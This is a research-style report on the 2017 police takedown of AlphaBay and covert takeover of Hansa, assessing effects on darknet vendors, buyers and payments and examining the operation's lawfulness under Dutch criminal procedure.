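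Most of the changes vendors made to their names and keys would not have hidden them from the police. A new key protects a vendor if someone has obtained the old one, but anyone can still recognise his name. If he changes his name but keeps his key, a casual buyer will not recognise him, but anyone who searches on Grams can immediately link the two accounts. Some vendors changed both but made mistakes, such as registering the new key with their old email address, which let the researchers identify them.

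Vendors from AlphaBay began arriving right after it closed, and their numbers levelled off in the last week of July. Arrivals from Hansa stopped around 22 July, two days after the police announcement, but vendors with no known past kept coming. TNO found that no vendors at all registered on 22 or 23 July.

Van Wegberg and Verburgh concluded that many vendors reacted to the news about Hansa by abandoning their identities and starting again. They compared such a vendor to a Michelin-starred restaurant that moves to another city and changes its name and phone number, and saw "the first signs of a game-changing police intervention".

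### Were the new vendors old ones in disguise?

This conclusion depends on who the 89 vendors with no known past were. If they were old vendors in hiding, many people lost their reputations because of the operation. If they were beginners, it may have had little effect on them. Grams cannot separate the two groups, because a well-disguised vendor looks exactly like a beginner. A few vendors tried to start over and failed. Others probably succeeded, but their number is unknown.

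The study does not report how many of Dream's new vendors had no known past before July 2017, but Hansa's records allow a rough comparison. About 48 percent of the Hansa vendors studied by van de Laarschot and van Wegberg had no known past on other markets, compared with 40 percent on Dream after the operation. The daily numbers are also close, at about 1.3 unknown vendors a day over Hansa's lifetime and 1.4 a day on Dream that summer. The two studies identified earlier accounts in different ways, and Dream was a larger market, but nothing here suggests an unusual number of vendors without a past.

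The timing can also be explained without panic. AlphaBay's vendors had 15 days before 20 July to find another market, and most of those who wanted to join Dream under their old names had probably done so by then. Beginners had no particular date to react to, so they would have kept arriving at the same pace, which would have produced the same pattern.

The two consecutive days without new vendors are harder to dismiss, because such a gap is unlikely to be chance at about four registrations a day. Vendors may have been waiting to see whether Dream was also under police control. But Dream went offline several times in the second half of July, and an outage could also have caused the gap.

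The small number of arrivals from Hansa is weak evidence that its vendors behaved differently from AlphaBay's, partly because Hansa was much smaller. The data that Cuevas and Christin used included 1,309 vendors on Hansa and 6,101 on AlphaBay. About 22 of Dream's new vendors had sold on Hansa and about 128 on AlphaBay, with those who had sold on both counted in each group. That is 1.7 percent of Hansa's vendors and 2.1 percent of AlphaBay's, too small a difference to show that the two groups behaved differently. Some of the 22 may have moved because AlphaBay closed, before they knew about the Hansa takeover. The study also counted only new registrations, so it would have missed any vendors who left Hansa for accounts they already had on Dream.

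The two versions of the study also give different figures for how many vendors changed their name or key. The figure was 46 percent of 117 vendors, or about 54, in the first version and 34 percent of 131, or about 45, in the final one. Adding vendors cannot reduce the number who had made a change, so the researchers must have reclassified some of them, though neither version explains this.

Vendors' behaviour on Dream is therefore compatible with the police theory but does not confirm it. The clearest result counts against the theory, since two-thirds of the vendors with a known past kept both their name and their key. Many of them had registered before 20 July, when they did not yet know about Hansa, but by that date the news that police had seized AlphaBay's servers had been public for a week.

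### Whether reputation still paid

Prices offer another way to measure trust, because buyers who rely on a vendor's record should be willing to pay more to someone with a good one. Chua (2021) measured trust by the reward vendors earn for reputation and found that, as the police theory predicts, the Hansa stage of the operation damaged trust but the AlphaBay stage did not.

A change in the reward for reputation can be hard to interpret, because distrust could raise or lower it. Buyers who fear a police trap might stop relying on ratings, since police could be running the site that displays them, and this would lower the reward. They might also pay more to deal with a vendor they have known for years, which would raise it.

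Researchers disagree about whether a good reputation reliably raises prices. *Reputational Returns in Online Illegal Drug Trade* (Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie, 2025) cites a review of earlier research in which about 41 percent of the studies found that reputation had no effect on price or a negative one. The paper examines whether a good reputation raises prices more for riskier goods. If it does, the average effect could change just because the mix of drugs on sale changed, as it might after a ban on fentanyl or the loss of a large market.

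The closures were so close together that anyone comparing prices before and after 20 July could also mistake a delayed effect of AlphaBay's closure for an effect of Hansa's. After Evolution collapsed, the prices of vendors who moved to other markets took seven to nine weeks to reach their lowest point. If AlphaBay's vendors followed the same course, their prices would have been lowest in late August or early September, well after Hansa closed.

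### What users wrote on Reddit

Users discussed darknet markets openly on two Reddit forums, r/DarkNetMarkets and r/dnmuk, until Reddit banned the forums in March 2018. In *A Qualitative Evaluation of Two Different Law Enforcement Approaches*, Bradley and Stringhini (2019) compared what people wrote there about AlphaBay and Hansa with the reaction to Operation Hyperion in autumn 2016.

Operation Hyperion also tried to frighten users, but without closing or running a market. Police in several countries contacted suspected buyers and vendors by letter, by phone and in person. They made some arrests but mostly gave warnings. Swedish police said they had spoken to 3,000 suspects, New Zealand police to 160 and the FBI to 150. Dutch police set up a darknet page that named users under investigation.

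The researchers counted activity on both forums week by week.

| | Week of Operation Hyperion | Week from 13 July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | Fell from 6,296 to 5,411 | Rose from 10,122 to 15,523 |
| Comments | Fell from 11,282 to 9,651 | Rose from 17,829 to 27,803 |
| Contributors | Fell from 8,683 to 7,882 | Rose from 15,181 to 22,035 |

Only the rise in July 2017 was statistically unusual. But the week from 13 July ended the day before the police closed Hansa, so people were reacting to the news about AlphaBay and did not yet know that the police were running Hansa. These figures therefore show how much users cared about losing the largest market, not how they reacted to the covert takeover.

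The researchers also searched for posts about each operation. They found 116 relevant posts about Hyperion, compared with 2,848 posts from July 2017 in which the post or a comment mentioned AlphaBay or Hansa. The second number is inflated because it includes vendor reviews and other unrelated discussions. Hyperion was also harder to search for, since someone who had received a police letter might not have known it was part of an international operation.

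#### Before users knew about the police

In the first week after AlphaBay went offline, people mostly wrote about losing money in escrow, orders they had paid for, ratings, and contact with trading partners. In about a quarter of the relevant comments, people speculated about what had happened. An exit scam was the most popular theory, as the FBI had hoped. Sceptics pointed out that administrators who plan to steal the money usually block withdrawals first, and AlphaBay's had not.

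Hardly any commenters planned to stop trading. Of 132 comments on whether to continue, two came from people who said they would leave for good and seven from people who wanted a break. The others discussed where to go next and recommended Hansa most often. Only three comments were explicitly negative about Hansa, and its supporters thought multisignature payment made it safer.

The ban on fentanyl divided forum users. In about half of the comments, they called it hypocritical or contrary to the darknet's libertarian principles. In the others, they said that fentanyl was dangerous and attracted police attention, and that banning it made Hansa less likely to be closed.

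On Hansa's last day a few people complained that they could not withdraw their money, but nobody predicted that the market was about to close.

#### After the announcements

From 13 July, users worried less about money and more about their data. The share of comments about consequences that mentioned financial losses fell from over 60 percent before that date to 13 percent afterwards. Some users wrote that it was worse for police to have their data than their bitcoin.

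Users themselves reasoned that police had steered AlphaBay's users to Hansa, since it was the most recommended alternative, and that the next market people recommended might also be a honeypot, a trap that looks like a normal service. This suspicion made it hard to agree on a new market. Dream was the obvious choice because of its size, but users found it unreliable and feared an exit scam. The smaller markets had too few vendors.

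Even so, in about 85 percent of the comments from 13 to 31 July that stated a decision, people said they would keep trading, down from about 93 percent before 13 July. The share who wanted to stop or take a break roughly doubled, from 7 to 15 percent. However, the later figures include the week before the takeover of Hansa became public.

Many who planned to continue said they would be more careful. Some would make only small purchases or buy from trusted vendors outside the markets. Others recommended encrypting every message with PGP, removing evidence from the home, or replacing bitcoin with Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. Users also wanted markets to stop offering to encrypt addresses, because the feature had made buyers lazy and helped the police.

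Users protected their confidence by blaming the victims, arguing that only people who had left money on the site or failed to encrypt their messages were in danger. For buyers who believed this, the news about Hansa was a reason to use PGP properly rather than quit. Some also remembered Hyperion, in which police had sent warnings about purchases made years earlier, and expected the police to be too overwhelmed by the new data to do much with it.

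About 19 percent of the comments that assessed the operation called it a success. Other users often accused their authors of spreading panic.

Bradley and Stringhini concluded that the closures of AlphaBay and Hansa probably had a greater impact than Hyperion, because the effects were more immediate and created more uncertainty. They could not check whether the forum posters were customers or were telling the truth. Many posts were missing, and users had deleted others. The forums probably also overstated how many people kept using darknet markets, since those who gave them up had little reason to keep discussing them.

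### How suspicion and trade continued together

Vendors kept listing goods in the days after the announcement. The Israeli security company Cyberint compared the remaining markets between 24 and 31 July for the BBC. According to IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost*, Dream gained more than 3,000 listings that week, an increase of about 3 percent. TradeRoute grew from 14,914 to 17,816 listings, and two smaller markets, Tochka and Wall Street Market, grew by more than 20 percent each.

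More listings do not prove that sales had recovered. Some vendors may have responded to their distrust by advertising the same goods on several markets, so that they would lose less if one turned out to be a trap. That would explain why the smaller markets grew faster than Dream.

The suspicion lasted beyond that summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Police Efforts Help to Erode Trust on Dark Web* describes later research by the security company Trend Micro, which found widespread concern that police were monitoring markets or that administrators were planning an exit scam. Users also complained of login problems and of attacks that flooded sites with traffic. In response, someone set up a site called DarkNet Trust to verify vendors. Such a site can help buyers avoid impostors, but even a verified vendor may be selling on a market police control.

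## Whether the darknet trade recovered

Listings and forum posts suggest that many people meant to keep trading after July 2017, but they don't show how much people spent. Bitcoin's public ledger is a better guide to spending. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* used the ledger, with address labels from Chainalysis, to follow payments to and from 31 markets between June 2011 and July 2019. Twenty-four of the markets closed in that time, about half in exit scams and most of the others in police raids. Total payments dropped after closures but recovered in nine days on average, and within about three days in half the cases.

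### How payments reveal displacement

The researchers counted users as having moved only if they started trading on another market after their own had closed. Suppose Alice and Carol both buy on AlphaBay. Alice counts as having moved if she first buys on Dream on 8 July, after AlphaBay has closed. Carol does not count, even if she now does all her shopping on Dream, because she had already bought something there in May.

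The method also wrongly counts returning users as beginners if nothing links their new wallet to their old one, a problem shared by the study of Dream's new vendors. Users who feared that police had their Hansa records had the most reason to switch to an unlinked wallet.

About 38 percent of users in the data made only one transaction, so many disappear even when no market closes. The researchers therefore looked at people who had also been active in the preceding week. Five days after a typical closure, the number of these returning users was still 85 percent of its level on the closing day.

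Users who moved to another market had traded a median of $3,883 in total, compared with $387 for those who did not, which helps explain how payments could recover even though some users left. On average, 66 percent of those who moved in the first week chose the same market, usually one of the largest. Only 4 percent moved to more than one market.

### The recovery after July 2017

These figures are averages over many closures. The study mentions a spike in activity at Hansa and Dream after AlphaBay closed in July 2017, but it gives no separate recovery time for that month's closures. Its preprint lists how much bitcoin each market received, which allows a rough comparison.

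| Markets | Period covered | Bitcoin received |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaBay | December 2014 to July 2017 | $529 million |
| Hansa | Until July 2017 | $61 million |
| Eight non-Russian markets still open or opened after Hansa closed, excluding card shops | March 2016 to July 2019 | $149 million |
| Hydra, a Russian market | November 2015 to July 2019 | $475 million |

Even if the eight markets had received all their money after Hansa closed, their combined average would have been only about $6 million a month, compared with $17 million for AlphaBay alone. Much of the recovery in total payments therefore seems to have come from Hydra. The researchers note that users of closed markets seldom moved to Russian ones, probably because of language and distance, so Hydra's growth is weak evidence of what AlphaBay's and Hansa's customers did.

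The gap is probably smaller than the table shows, because Chainalysis does not know all of a market's addresses. Its figure of $61 million received by Hansa is plausible, since Cuevas and colleagues calculated $50 million in sales from the seized records. Its figure for Dream looks too low. Dream had about 100,000 listings in July 2017, roughly four times as many as Hansa, yet by Chainalysis's count it received slightly less over three years than Hansa did in two.

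### Buyers came back faster than sellers

*Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces through Bitcoin transaction networks* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2024) separated sellers from buyers by their payment patterns. Users counted as sellers if they had received at least $100 in at least ten payments, and at least three times as much as they had sent. They also had to have been active for at least ten days, with an average of no more than ten days between transactions. Everyone else counted as a buyer.

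The numbers of buyers and sellers fell sharply in late 2017. The number of buyers soon returned to its earlier level, but the number of sellers did not. The largest fall was among sellers active on several markets at once, whose number had dropped by 99 percent by the end of March 2018. Three months later only two were left, and there were still very few when the data ended in early 2021. The median income of those who sold only on markets fell by 47 percent before rising above its earlier level.

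This is the best evidence in the payment data that the operation did lasting damage, but the study treats the closures of AlphaBay and Hansa as one event. AlphaBay's closure alone would have removed many sellers from the multi-market group, because most of that group sold there. Two more markets closed that autumn. Police raided the Russian Anonymous Marketplace in September, and TradeRoute's administrators carried out an exit scam in October.

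Some of the missing sellers may also have become harder to recognise. A vendor who reacted to the police by using a separate wallet for each market would still be in business, but would look like several vendors who each sold on one market. Cyberint's count of listings also fits poorly with a near-total retreat to single markets, at least in the first days, since listings rose on all four remaining markets it compared in late July 2017.

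### Direct trade outside the markets

Buyers and vendors who trust each other can leave the market, arrange orders through a messaging app, and pay from wallet to wallet. They save the market's fee but give up its escrow.

*Emergence and structure of decentralised trade networks around dark web marketplaces* (Nadini, Bracci and colleagues, 2022) examined direct payments between users of 40 markets from June 2011 to January 2021. The researchers found $30 billion in direct payments, compared with $3.8 billion sent to the markets. They could not tell which direct payments were purchases, because two users may also send each other bitcoin for legal reasons or to settle a debt.

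The researchers therefore also looked for stable pairs, meaning two users who paid each other more often than chance would predict, given how active each was. They found 137,667 such pairs, which exchanged $1.5 billion. About 37,000 people apparently met a partner on a market, because their first direct payment came after both had used it. Their trade was worth about $417 million, equal to 11 percent of what the markets received.

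Stable pairs hardly reacted when a market closed. Before a closure, the other pairs together exchanged about ten times as much as the stable ones, but most of those pairs stopped trading after it. Within a few weeks, the stable pairs were exchanging more than the others.

Nadini and colleagues analysed 33 closures together and did not examine the 2017 operation separately. Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues examined it separately and found that direct payments rose afterwards while payments to markets fell. By early 2021, the median income of people who sold only directly had risen to almost six times its earlier level.

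Some trade probably moved off the markets, but these figures exaggerate how much. Bitcoin's price was rising steeply in late 2017. Vendors usually set their prices in dollars, so a gram of cocaine would have cost about the same, but any other transfer of bitcoin between users was worth more in dollars. Direct payments had also exceeded payments to markets since 2011. The clearest growth among stable pairs who met on a market came much later, in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting the post. They exchanged $145 million that year, nearly six times as much as in 2018.

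Police cannot covertly take over direct trade, because it has no shared server from which they can copy passwords and addresses. Bitcoin payments remain in the ledger, however, and police who seize a vendor's unlocked phone may be able to read his customers' orders.

### How later markets and users adapted

Users have since adopted several habits that would have protected them on Hansa, but most of these began earlier or have other causes.

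According to *Online Black-Markets*, buyers were already using PGP keys to recognise vendors on other markets when the FBI seized Silk Road in 2013, before Hansa opened. Later markets made this easier. Archetyp, which opened around 2020, encouraged newcomers to post a signed message linking their account to an earlier one.

Monero has gradually replaced bitcoin on many markets. CyberInsider's *Largest Western Darknet Market Abacus Vanishes in Suspected Exit Scam* reports that nearly half of the markets launched in 2024 accepted only Monero, up from just over a third in 2023. Police had found Hansa's servers by tracing a bitcoin payment, which gave users a reason to switch, but so did every other case in which police traced bitcoin. Monero would not have protected buyers who typed their delivery addresses into Hansa's order form.

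The same article describes a move to shops run by individual vendors and to the messaging service Telegram, and links it to the disappearance of large markets in general. Invitation-only shops would be a more direct response to the Hansa operation, because a small group of customers is harder for outsiders to watch. But police can still arrest the owner and run the shop themselves, as they did with Hansa, or enter it using an arrested customer's account.

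Sarah Fares, writing for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, reports that users adopted the messaging tools XMPP and Tox as a fallback after AlphaBay closed in the summer of 2017. AlphaBay's sudden closure explains this well enough, since it cut vendors off from their customers overnight.

Encrypting one's own messages is the habit most closely connected with Hansa, because forum users recommended it in July 2017 after learning how police had collected addresses. Researchers would need to compare a later market's order records with Hansa's to find out whether buyers followed the advice.

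### The closure of Archetyp and its aftermath

Archetyp was one of the largest drug markets when police closed it in June 2025. Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025) reported that it had about 3,200 vendors, more than 600,000 users and at least €250 million in trade over more than five years. Police arrested its administrator in Spain and posted a seizure notice on the site on 16 June.

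Archetyp's users had been suspicious for weeks because the site kept showing maintenance messages, some of its links failed and the moderators explained nothing. According to Fares, people debated whether police had infiltrated the market or the administrators were preparing an exit scam.

Despite their suspicion, vendors were back on forums within hours of the market's disappearance, showing proof of their identity and looking for their customers. Many moved to the markets Abacus and TorZon. Within two days, scammers had opened a fake "Archetyp V2".

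Abacus was the obvious choice because it had accounted for 70 percent of trade on Western markets that accepted bitcoin in 2024, according to ForkLog's *Abacus Market Suspected of $12 Million Exit Scam*. The newcomers pushed its monthly sales up to $6.3 million. In late June, users began to complain that they could not withdraw their money. The administrator attributed the problem to the extra traffic and to attacks on the site. AMBCrypto reports that deposits fell from about $230,000 a day in mid-June to $13,000 by 10 July. Abacus went offline by that date or soon afterwards.

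The tracing company TRM Labs wrote in *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* that the administrators had probably taken the money, but that police might have secretly seized the market. Quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Abacus Market Shutters After Exit Scam, Say Experts*, the company said that if it was an exit scam, the flood of new users had made Abacus conspicuous and its administrators afraid of being next. If so, the takedown of one market caused a second to close without any police action against it.

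Police also pursued the customers of markets they had already closed. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) reports on arrests in an operation that involved 14 countries and ran from May 2025 to October 2026. *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen* (Lahousse, 2026) names the markets as Archetyp, Bohemia, Nemesis, Kingdom and Tor2Door. An earlier operation used information from the last four, according to Europol's *270 arrested in global dark web crackdown* (2025), and another led to 288 arrests in 2023.

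### Market revenue in 2025

The newest estimates put the trade well above its level in Hansa's time. The United Nations drugs office (UNODC) page *Drug supply>>Dark Web* cites an estimate of $2.5 billion in darknet market sales in 2025. CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026) gives a slightly higher figure from Chainalysis, which covers drug vendors as well as markets, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. TRM Labs found that payments connected with darknet markets grew by 20 percent in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*.

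For 2020, Nadini and colleagues cite an earlier Chainalysis estimate of just over $1.5 billion. Tracing companies keep finding more addresses and raising their old estimates, so the two-thirds increase since then does not show that the trade grew by that much. Chainalysis's *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised its figure for all cryptocurrency crime in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year.

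Totals based on traceable payments also leave out most trade in Monero. Particle.news' *Operation Deep Sentinel Seizes Archetyp Market, Arrests Administrator* reports that Archetyp's €250 million was in Monero, so one of the largest markets in Europe would barely have appeared in the bitcoin data. After police closed Archetyp, some of its customers moved to Abacus and paid in bitcoin, which could have raised recorded sales.

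### Looking for an effect of Hansa in the payments

Any lasting damage from the takeover itself should have begun after 20 July 2017, when users learned of it, rather than after 5 July, when AlphaBay disappeared. Bitcoin's ledger is precise enough to separate the two dates, but Fonseca dos Reis and colleagues counted buyers and sellers by quarter, so both closures fall in the same period.

Archetyp's users crowded into Abacus, the largest bitcoin market in the West. If they had learned from Hansa that the most recommended market might be a trap, they would have spread out over several smaller ones. By 2025, at least, any caution users had learned from Hansa was too weak to keep them away from the largest market.

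A better test would compare people who used Hansa in its last month with AlphaBay customers who had never used it. Both groups lived through the same rise in bitcoin's price, exit scams and spread of Monero. If Hansa's users quit more often or moved more of their trade off the markets, the difference could be due to the takeover. None of these payment studies makes that comparison.

Even this test would not easily isolate the effect of distrust. Hansa's users had also lost money in escrow, and some had reason to think that police knew their home addresses, so they might have quit without trusting other markets any less. If the news also made AlphaBay's customers more cautious, as the police hoped, comparing the two groups would understate the effect.

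## Whether the operation was lawful

On 3 July 2019 the Rotterdam District Court accepted the police takeover of Hansa as a lawful infiltration and sentenced a vendor on the market to five years in prison. He had laundered more than €800,000 in bitcoin and, with others, delivered over 22,000 drug orders. The court convicted two co-defendants the next day. Oerlemans and Van Wegberg, who analysed the judgment later that year, found its reasoning brief and noted that the defence had not raised several obvious arguments. As a result, the court did not test some of the most doubtful parts of the operation.

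### The scandal behind the Dutch rules

In the early 1990s a Dutch police team known as the IRT let informants bring drugs into the country, hoping the informants would rise in a criminal organisation and lead police to its bosses. Large quantities of the drugs reached the market. The authorities disbanded the team in 1993, two ministers resigned the following year, and parliament set up an inquiry into how detectives worked.

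The inquiry led to the Special Investigative Powers Act, which took effect on 1 February 2000, according to a guideline for prosecutors in the government gazette, Staatscourant (2014). The act added infiltration, observation and undercover purchases to the Code of Criminal Procedure and set conditions for each. It also restricted the practice that had caused the scandal, in which police know where dangerous goods are and deliberately leave them in circulation. Dutch lawyers call this *doorlaten*, or letting through.

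Unlike in the IRT affair, police officers at Hansa did the undercover work themselves instead of relying on informants, and they did not import any drugs. But they also watched drug shipments go out while pursuing a larger aim, so the rules that came out of the IRT affair apply directly to the Hansa operation.

### Who had to approve the infiltration

Under article 126h of the code, a prosecutor can order police officers to join or assist a group whose members are reasonably suspected of planning or committing crimes. The suspected crime must be serious enough to allow pre-trial detention and must gravely breach the legal order. The investigation must urgently require the infiltration. The prosecutor has to give the order in writing, describe the group and explain how the officers will work. The order must also cover any offences the prosecutor can foresee the officers committing.

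Running a drug market is normally a crime, so the officers needed this permission for routine tasks such as releasing a buyer's payment to a cocaine dealer. NL Times reported that when reporters asked in July 2017 whether police were allowed to do this, the police answered that it was an infiltration. The Rotterdam court agreed, confirming that a prosecutor had given an order under article 126h and holding that the order covered the officers' work on the site, including their test purchases.

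Dutch law does not require a judge to approve an infiltration, even one on this scale. The prosecution service's own Central Review Committee advises on planned infiltrations. Oerlemans and Van Wegberg point out that the European Court of Human Rights prefers a judge to be involved, and cite three of its rulings, against Russia, Germany and Georgia. But the court has accepted supervision by prosecutors where the procedure offered enough safeguards. A defendant would therefore have to show that the Dutch safeguards were inadequate, not just that no judge had signed the order.

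The law was written for officers who join a gang, but the Hansa officers ran a service with tens of thousands of active customers. Dutch legislators had said in 1999 that police could use infiltration online under the same conditions as offline. In January 2017, five months before the takeover, Oerlemans (2017) examined how Dutch law should regulate online undercover work in *Investigating cybercrime*, dividing such work into test purchases, undercover contact with individuals, and infiltration. The Hansa officers did all three, and the court treated everything as infiltration.

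A planned new code would keep the infiltration power but renumber it as article 2.8.12. A draft decree by the Dutch justice ministry defines infiltration to include working with or assisting a single person as well as a group. That would make no difference to a case like Hansa, which involved many people.

#### The administrators' accounts

The judgment does not make clear the legal basis or conditions under which police used the two administrators' accounts. Oerlemans had argued earlier that officers may take over a suspect's account if he cooperates voluntarily and shares his login details. The lesser power of systematic information gathering is then sufficient, but officers need an order for infiltration if they commit an offence through the account, for example by providing an illegal service.

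The Hansa officers had such an order, and they say the two men gave them the login details after being arrested. That would satisfy Oerlemans's conditions if the men cooperated freely. But they were in custody, and no court in the Rotterdam case appears to have examined how voluntary their help was.

The four moderators were civilians who helped to run the site under police direction, and Dutch law has separate rules for civilians who infiltrate a group for the police. Rechtspraak's *(Criminele) burgerinfiltratie*, a text on the website of the Dutch courts, explains that this method needs a basis in statute because it can infringe fundamental rights and endanger the integrity of an investigation. Under article 126w, the prosecutor makes an agreement with the civilian. The moderators had made no such agreement, because they thought they were still working for the old administrators. They were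 probably targets of the infiltration rather than infiltrators, even though the police benefited from their work.

### Whether police incited anyone to deal

Article 126h bars an infiltrating officer from leading anyone to commit offences they did not already intend to commit. Lawyers call this the Tallon test, after a 1979 Supreme Court case. An officer may, for example, buy drugs from someone who is offering them, but may not persuade a reluctant person to start dealing.

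The Rotterdam court found no incitement. In its view, the police had taken over Hansa unnoticed and kept it running as before, and nothing showed that they had led vendors or buyers to commit crimes those people did not already intend. The court reached the same conclusion about the new vendors the police admitted and the discount the police offered, reasoning that the people involved already meant to trade in drugs on this particular hidden site.

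This is convincing for the man on trial. He had made more than 22,000 deliveries, so he can hardly have begun dealing because of something the police did in the summer of 2017. It also holds for most vendors who came from AlphaBay, since they had been selling drugs there days earlier. Police influenced where they sold, but selling the same drugs on a different website is the same kind of offence.

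A first-time vendor who joined in July would have a better argument. The court inferred the newcomers' intent largely from their presence on a hidden drug market, which is reasonable for most of them. But someone might have opened an account out of curiosity and started selling only after an officer, posing as an administrator, offered him a discount. A court would then have to consider what the officer wrote and what the man had planned before reading it.

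The European Court of Human Rights would look more closely at the officers' behaviour. In *Bannikova v. Russia* (2010), it asked whether undercover officers had remained essentially passive. Signs of pressure include approaching the suspect first, repeating an offer after a refusal and offering an unusually high price. A general discount is a milder inducement than any of these, but the police still offered it to encourage trade. Better service probably affected more people than any other change, but it would be very hard to classify as pressure on any one of them.

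### The duty to seize drugs

Article 126ff is the bigger problem for the police. Officers carrying out an order, such as one for infiltration, must seize goods that are illegal to possess because they endanger health or safety if they learn where those goods are. Drugs clearly qualify, and the article sets no minimum quantity.

The law allows two exceptions to the duty to seize. Officers may delay a seizure in the interest of the investigation if they intend to make it later. For example, they may follow a parcel to the buyer's door and seize it there. A prosecutor may also lift the duty for a weighty investigative reason, but must issue a written order stating which goods it covers, why, and for how long. Because of the IRT affair, the prosecutor also needs permission from the board that heads the prosecution service.

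The duty of police to seize the drugs in a Hansa order depended on what they knew about it. Suppose Alice orders ecstasy from Bob and encrypts her address herself. Police can see the order, but they don't know where Bob keeps his stock or where the parcel is going. Because they don't know where the drugs are, they probably have no duty to seize them.

If Alice ticks the site's encryption box instead, police can read her address. They know where the parcel will be in a few days, but not where it is now. A strict reading of the law would require them to try to stop the parcel. On a looser reading, they know only its destination until the postal company finds it. The difference matters because the police changed the site to collect as many readable addresses as possible, and the more they collected, the more often they may have been obliged to act.

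The Dutch police tried to stop some of the parcels by passing buyers' addresses to postal companies and Europol. They have no power to seize parcels abroad, so this may have been all they could do once a parcel had left the Netherlands. But many parcels to foreign buyers started in the Netherlands, where the police could have seized them if they had known who was sending them.

NL Times reports that the police also said they followed up large consignments. This was a sensible use of limited officers, but article 126ff does not exempt small parcels. Nobody has published how many parcels the police stopped. WIRED states that Dutch law required police to track every transaction and report it to Europol. This may be a loose description of the same duty, although article 126ff is about seizing goods, not reporting orders.

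Prosecutors could have avoided the problem with a written order lifting the ban on letting goods through. Oerlemans and Van Wegberg mention no such order, and they found it striking that the defence never raised the ban. The Rotterdam court therefore did not rule on it.

The defence may have left the argument out because winning it would probably not have helped the client. Under article 359a of the code, a court can respond to a serious procedural error by reducing the sentence, excluding evidence or, in extreme cases, ending the prosecution. But it normally does so only if the broken rule was meant to protect the defendant. The duty to seize drugs protects the public from the drugs and the police from corruption, so a dealer would struggle to show that a breach had wronged him.

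If courts take this view, hardly anyone can enforce the rule most relevant to a police-run drug market. A buyer harmed by drugs that police had let through would have a more direct interest, but would have to bring a civil claim and prove which order the drugs came from.

### Recording messages and entering computers

In 2017 Dutch police could use several powers to obtain data secretly, but they did not yet have a general power to hack.

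| Power | Available in June 2017? | Who approves it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration (article 126h) | Yes | Prosecutor | Taking part in or assisting a criminal group |
| Interception (article 126m) | Yes | Prosecutor, with permission from an investigating judge | Recording private communications sent through a provider |
| Network search (article 125j) | Yes | Depends on who may search the premises | Reaching data on computers elsewhere from a place that police are searching |
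| Hacking power (article 126nba) | No, only from 1 March 2019 | Prosecutor, with permission from an investigating judge | Secretly entering a suspect's computer, for example to find its location or copy data |

#### Messages and passwords

The court held that taking part in Hansa's message traffic was part of the infiltration. That reasoning plainly covers an officer who answers a vendor's question, but it less clearly covers software that saved thousands of messages between other people before encrypting them.

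The police could argue that they did not intercept anything. A buyer who asked Hansa to encrypt an address first typed it into a form on the site, so whoever ran Hansa necessarily received the readable text. By the same argument, an infiltrator is allowed to remember what people tell him, and the altered software similarly recorded what buyers told the site's operators.

The argument against this is that Alice was writing to Bob and gave the site her message only so that it could encrypt it for him. If police had recorded the same message at an internet provider, they would have needed an investigating judge's permission. The defence could have argued that police should not be able to use infiltration to avoid that requirement. Oerlemans and Van Wegberg list the use of powers other than infiltration among the obvious points that the defence failed to raise.

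Recording passwords on Hansa raises similar questions, but it is harder to justify using them to enter vendors' accounts on other websites, as the authorities reportedly did. It is not clear which country's police did this. Oerlemans's argument about voluntary cooperation would not apply, because a vendor whose password police had secretly copied had not agreed to let them into his account on Dream Market.

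Oerlemans and Van Wegberg suggest that a network search or the hacking power might provide a legal basis for secretly taking over accounts. Only the network search existed in 2017, and its limits were uncertain. The law ties it to the search of a place, such as a suspect's home. In December 2018, The Hague Court of Appeal considered whether police could also carry out a network search after they had finished searching the place (Oerlemans, 2019, *Hof Den Haag 19 december 2018*). Officers who logged in to a vendor's account from their own desks in July 2017, without having searched his home, would have had difficulty relying on this power.

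#### The Excel file

Whether police needed a hacking power to use the beacon file depends on whether they entered the vendors' computers. They did not break through any security. The vendors opened the file themselves, and the only information police are known to have received is what a computer reveals whenever it loads a picture from the internet.

On the other hand, police disguised the Excel file as something the vendor needed and designed it to make his computer do something he would have refused to do. Its only purpose was to get around the protection that Tor gave him. The 2019 law expressly allows police to enter a computer to establish its user's location or identity. That was the aim of the file, but the law does not settle whether using a file like this counts as entering a computer.

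If it does, the police lacked a specific power for it in 2017 and would have had to rely on their order for infiltration. They could argue that an infiltrator may hand a suspect a marked object, and that the Excel file was the digital equivalent. The Rotterdam court did not mention the file in its summary of what infiltration covered, but the file may have played no part in that vendor's case.

The later hacking power has stricter conditions. According to an official explanation in Staatscourant (2019), police who want to copy data or make it inaccessible must suspect an offence that the government has listed for this purpose and seriously breaches the legal order. They also need an urgent investigative reason, which may be lacking in minor cases of forgery or money laundering. A study by the justice ministry's research centre, WODC (2025), also discusses technical inspection of the tools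 and supervision by an outside inspectorate. If police repeated the Hansa operation today and treated the Excel file as hacking, an investigating judge would have to approve the use of the file, but still would not have to approve the takeover itself.

### Evidence from and for other countries

Police normally need another state's consent or a treaty to investigate on its territory. Lithuania and Germany cooperated with the Dutch on the takeover itself.

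The Excel file was different, because police could not know which country a vendor was in until he opened it. In *Strafrechtelijke aspecten van cybercriminaliteit en digitale opsporing*, Oerlemans and Van Toor (2022) describe this as a general problem in digital investigations, because data can easily be abroad, where the police in principle have no authority. Some lawyers argue that police may act alone, within limits, if they cannot locate a suspect or server with reasonable effort. This argument fits the Excel file well, since the file was meant to reveal the vendor's location.

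If police did violate another country's sovereignty, that country's government could complain, but the evidence would stay in a Dutch defendant's case. Dutch courts do not treat such a violation as an error that harmed the defendant, because the right to sovereignty belongs to the other state.

Hansa data also went to dozens of other countries, where defendants could ask their own courts to reject it. The article by Oerlemans and Van Wegberg covers Dutch law and does not discuss any foreign judgments on Hansa evidence. How courts generally treat foreign police work gives some idea of how such a challenge would go.

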